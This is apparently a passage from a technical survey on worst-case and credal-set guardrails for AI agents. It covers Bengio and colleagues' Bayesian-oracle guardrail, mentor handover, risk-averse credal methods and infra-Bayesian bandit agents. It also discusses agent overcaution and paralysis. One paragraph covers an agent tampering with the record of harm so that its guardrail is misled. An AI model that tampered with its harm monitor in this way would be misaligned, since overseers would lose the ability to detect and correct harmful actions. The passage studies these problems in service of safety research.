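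Later work also adjusts caution but has similar limits. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) penalises every action other than a baseline, and raises the penalty until the long-run loss rate is at most α. It assumes that the baseline never causes a loss, which would be false if the baseline is to do nothing while the old disk fails. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds a safety filter's average error rate but doesn't rule out individual unsafe steps. The system may be able to recover from those steps, but a company can't recover from losing the only copy of its records.

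*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee for language models that can withhold an answer. With high probability, its bound on the error rate among released answers holds at all steps simultaneously. But the bound includes a margin that roughly halves each time the number of released answers quadruples, so the bound is loosest at the start.

Irreversible harm may happen long before a guarantee about the long-run average is useful. Suppose the migration agent uses Lekeufack and colleagues' rule with the figures above, starts at λ = 1, and can destroy records whenever λ is above 0. With K = 1, the bound on the average after t migrations is 0.05 + 11/t, so the first eleven migrations could all destroy records without violating it. The update rule wouldn't prevent this either, because λ would still be 0.05 at the eleventh. The bound falls to 6.1% after 1,000 migrations, but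 the company would probably have stopped using the agent before then.

A larger step size would make the agent react faster, and a lower starting point would delay the first loss. Neither change removes the problem, because every harmless step raises λ and the agent takes more risk until a loss occurs.

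## What happened when learning agents were built on worst-case rules?

An agent that grows bolder after every harmless step becomes careful again only after it has done some damage. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose checking each action beforehand with a guardrail separate from the agent. The guardrail finds the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis about the world that is still plausible given the data, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold C.

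### Which hypotheses can block an action

The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data so far. It keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. (This α has nothing to do with the error rate of a conformal set.) Suppose the agent has three hypotheses about a migration script:

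| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm | Kept at α = 0.10 | Kept at α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script is the tested version | 0.70 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| Someone made a small change | 0.25 | 0.10 | yes | yes |
| Someone rewrote it | 0.05 | 0.30 | no | yes |

With C = 0.20, the guardrail lets the script run at α = 0.10, where the highest probability of harm among the remaining hypotheses is 0.10, and blocks it at α = 0.04, where the highest is 0.30. Averaging over the hypotheses would give 0.075. The remaining hypotheses act as a credal set, and the guardrail compares C with the set's upper probability of harm. It uses the posteriors only to select which hypotheses belong to the set.

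Let π be the prior probability of the true hypothesis, meaning its probability before any data. If α < δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most the highest among the kept hypotheses, at every step and for every action.

The proof relies on the true hypothesis having generated the data, which makes the data unlikely to count heavily against it. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δπ is at most δ. As long as this posterior stays at or above δπ, it is larger than α. The guardrail then keeps the true hypothesis, because the combined posterior used for comparison is at most 1. Unlike standard conformal guarantees, this one doesn't require exchangeability, so it holds even when the agent's actions change the data.

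The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the list, the posteriors to be exact, and harm to be specified. It also requires α to shrink as the list grows. With a million equally likely hypotheses and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.00000005, so a hypothesis that the data have almost ruled out can still block an action.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. The hypotheses "harm occurred" and "the record shows harm" predict the same data until the record first fails, so the data before then can't favour either. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both until that point, so it can block the first attempt if tampering itself counts as harm. After a successful attempt, the data would start to favour the wrong hypothesis.

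### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. The bandit had 10 arms, and each episode lasted at most 25 steps. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average reward of each arm. If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The most rewarding arms were therefore also the most dangerous.

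Over 10,000 episodes, a small α led the guardrail to reject almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the hypotheses, sometimes better on both reward and deaths and sometimes worse on both. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms whose true probability of harm was 0.5.

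The hidden list could take 1,024 values, all equally likely at the start. The bound therefore holds with 95% probability only if α is below about 0.00005, and it gives no guarantee once α reaches about 0.001. So the agent probably had no guarantee at the values of α where it accomplished much. This is the most discouraging result of the test, because the set of hypotheses was small and contained the truth by design, and an agent in an open environment has neither advantage.

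A limit on the risk of each step can also permit a lot of risk over an episode. A guardrail that used the true probabilities still allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of dying. Keeping the risk below 5% for the whole episode would require a limit of about 0.2% per step.

### A harm threshold compared with Γ-maximin

The guardrail and Γ-maximin both use the worst distribution in a set, but the guardrail doesn't take utility into account. In the original migration, destruction has an upper probability of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.20 blocks the full run now. It also blocks the partial run, which could lose only 16 instead of 40. If success were worth 1,000 instead of 10, Γ-maximin would choose the full run, with a lower expectation of 688, but the guardrail would still block it. If the upper probability were 0.18, the guardrail would permit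 the full run, but Γ-maximin would choose to ask a person, because asking is worth 2 and the full run would have a lower expectation of only 1.

A designer may well prefer the threshold because it doesn't require a utility for destroyed records and no reward can override it. But somebody still has to choose C, and a sensible choice depends on how bad the harm is and what the agent gives up by refusing. A threshold also works badly when refusing is dangerous. If the old disk may fail, a guardrail that checks only the proposed actions could block both runs and leave the records on that disk.

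### Later guardrails from the same group

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a guardrail that considers the worst case across interpretations of "harm". It raises a warning if the probability of harm crosses a threshold, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) no longer take the maximum over hypotheses. Their guardrail uses one approximate posterior to compare the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set amount. An increase from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while one from 30% to 31% adds only 0.05, so the guardrail is strictest where harm would otherwise be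 rare. A hypothesis with a posterior of 0.05 can now block an answer only by shifting the average.

The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two quantities. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and the other is the most that training can multiply that share. The researchers argue that both are small but accept that neither can be computed directly in practice. They also exclude mistakes caused by too little data, which credal sets are meant to guard against.

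The 2024 paper lists excessive caution as an open problem and suggests that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) develop this idea in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it could lose far more than it could gain from an unfamiliar plan. If even its best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, it hands control to a mentor. With L = 100, a 2% chance of receiving −100 forever is enough to trigger the handover, even if the reward would otherwise always be 1.

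The agent also lets a mentor take over at random, with a probability that falls to 10% by step 1,000 and 1% by step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, and that a mentor will always be the first to trigger any sufficiently simple kind of unprecedented event. The agent therefore avoids paralysis without a credal set, by treating novelty as a reason for pessimism. But the proofs concern an idealised agent that nobody could run exactly, and they guarantee safety only if the mentors are safe and always available.

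### Guarding against bad luck as well as bad estimates

Γ-maximin protects an agent from relying on the wrong probability, but it still averages over outcomes, so it will accept a known risk of disaster if the average is good enough. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* therefore combines credal sets with conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst share τ of cases. For a loss L, this equals

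min over v of { v + E[max(L − v, 0)]/τ }.

The best v is the loss at which the worst cases begin. For the migration with three possible outcomes, it is 4 when τ = 0.05. Given v, the agent counts only the part of each action's loss that exceeds v. It picks the action whose expected excess is smallest under the worst distribution in the credal set, which is Γ-maximin applied to excess losses.

The clearest test is a simulated drive across a grid with 64 open cells. The direct route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected reward is 20.4, and it ends in a crash 27% of the time. A 26-step detour has no crashes and always earns 14. The agent plans from a fixed set of past observations. For each cell, its credal set contains every crash probability that makes the observations at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting probability does. If the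 agent has seen no crashes in a cell, the highest probability in the set is 0.85 after one observation of that cell, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

The researchers generated 150 sets of observations and ran 1,000 drives for each. The agent with credal sets never crashed, but it gave up nearly a third of the expected reward. An agent that minimised conditional value at risk using the single best estimate drove into the hazard when it had few observations, because it took a record without crashes to mean that no crash was possible. An agent that maximised expected reward crashed in about 27% of its drives.

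The detour has the higher expected reward only if a crash counts as a loss of more than about 31, and the test uses 8. So the credal agent is better only for someone who thinks a crash is that bad, or who cares about the worst tenth of drives apart from their effect on the average.

The agent also needs to know the rest of the map very well. It had seen each ordinary cell 1,000 times without a crash, which keeps the worst-case probability of a crash on the detour to 4.6%. With 100 observations per cell, it would be about 38%, and the detour would no longer look safe. For most actions in an open environment, an agent's experience is closer to 100 observations than to 1,000. On a larger map with 8,126 open cells, the agent again never crashed and gave up only 3% of the expected reward, but it had seen every safe cell 10,000 times.

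The same trade-off appeared in a simulated hospital triage where the agent had little data on one group of patients. The simulation assigned a loss of 20 to sending home a patient with sepsis and a loss of 8 to sending a healthy patient to intensive care. About 6 of the 4,000 training patients had sepsis with unusual symptoms, while a representative sample would have included about 120. Compared with minimizing expected loss under a single estimate, the credal method reduced conditional value at risk from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the average loss by 21%, from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the credal method's decision rule to a single estimate also improved the worst cases, but it roughly tripled the average loss because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care. When the training data included 30 of the unusual sepsis cases, most of the credal method's advantage disappeared.

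The method widens its credal set when a case is unfamiliar, meaning that few training cases have a similar representation inside a neural network. The researchers tested it on microscope images of tissue, corrupted at five levels of severity, and repeated the training three times. The credal method matched or improved on the other methods' conditional value at risk. Its average loss was slightly higher on clean images and lower on badly corrupted ones.

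Some of that advantage comes from the log-loss, which penalises a confident mistake without limit. The gap between the methods was smaller with a bounded loss. The method also has no formal guarantee, and it could fail if the network represents a dangerous case as similar to harmless ones. Still, the result is the best evidence here for using credal sets in open environments, because the test images differed from the training images in ways the method wasn't trained on.

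### Infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, using the update that carries over value from branches that didn't happen.

In their first comparison, one arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and a second arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, perhaps because an opponent sets them. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It does better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that are certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm, so the comparison is weak.

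They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing $1. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no range of probabilities to guard against. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies, including their effect on the prediction.

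In the third and most informative test, one of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and plans for the worse case. Regret here is the total expected reward the agent gives up compared with someone who knows the true world.

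| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior and exactly as well as one with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to high regret because it picks the worse arm nearly every time. The median doesn't reflect the rare catastrophes, but the Bayesian agent still does better in these worlds when they are counted. Even if its regret were 960, the highest figure reported, in every risky world, its average would rise by only about 10.

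The prior also had to be very wrong to cause trouble. The reported regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave higher rewards would then avoid the trapped arm if it gave risky worlds a probability above 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent is protected without anyone choosing that probability, but someone still has to include the risky world in its set.

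Infra-Bayesianism is supposed to help most when the world is too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to be exactly right. The trap test doesn't check this, because the agent's set contained the true world. The agent also handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, a small set of hypotheses and no changing state, so it couldn't yet plan even the drive across the grid.

### How hard it is to learn against a credal set

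Scaling up such an agent raises a computational problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) analyses it mathematically, without experiments. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. One hypothesis is true, but the agent doesn't know which. At each step, the agent picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. The adversary represents whatever the true hypothesis leaves unspecified about the environment.

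Kosoy and Pathak measure regret against V*, the highest lower expectation that any arm has under the true hypothesis:

regret after T steps = T·V* − the agent's expected total reward.

This is a modest standard, because an agent can have low regret and still give up a lot of average reward. In the bandit with ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, V* is 0.4. If the mean reward were always 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, an agent that stayed with the second arm would have no regret, although it would average 0.3 less per step than if it had chosen the first.

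*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* had already shown that, for a large class of these problems, total regret over T steps need not grow faster than about √T, but it gave no limit on the computation required. Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm that achieves this rate in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. It works when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, and when the rewards and the constraints on average outcomes are linear. Regret per step then shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many steps.

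The algorithm evaluates arms by their worst case but explores optimistically. It starts with a small set of possible average outcomes, chooses the arm with the best worst-case score based on that set, and enlarges the set when the observed average lies too far outside it. It therefore learns how bad an arm can be by trying it. The regret bound still holds because the loss at each step is limited, but trial and error is a poor way to find out which migrations destroy records.

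The problem becomes NP-hard with small changes, such as letting the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all ways to divide a total probability of 1 among several results), letting the arms form a general polytope, or making the constraints slightly more complex. No polynomial-time algorithm can then solve every case unless P = NP, and even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

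The migration agent can still learn to choose among its five actions. For a finite list of k actions, an existing algorithm runs in polynomial time and has a regret of at most about √(kT) over T rounds. But an agent that writes its own commands has far too many possible actions to list, so those actions would need some structure that makes both planning and learning easy.
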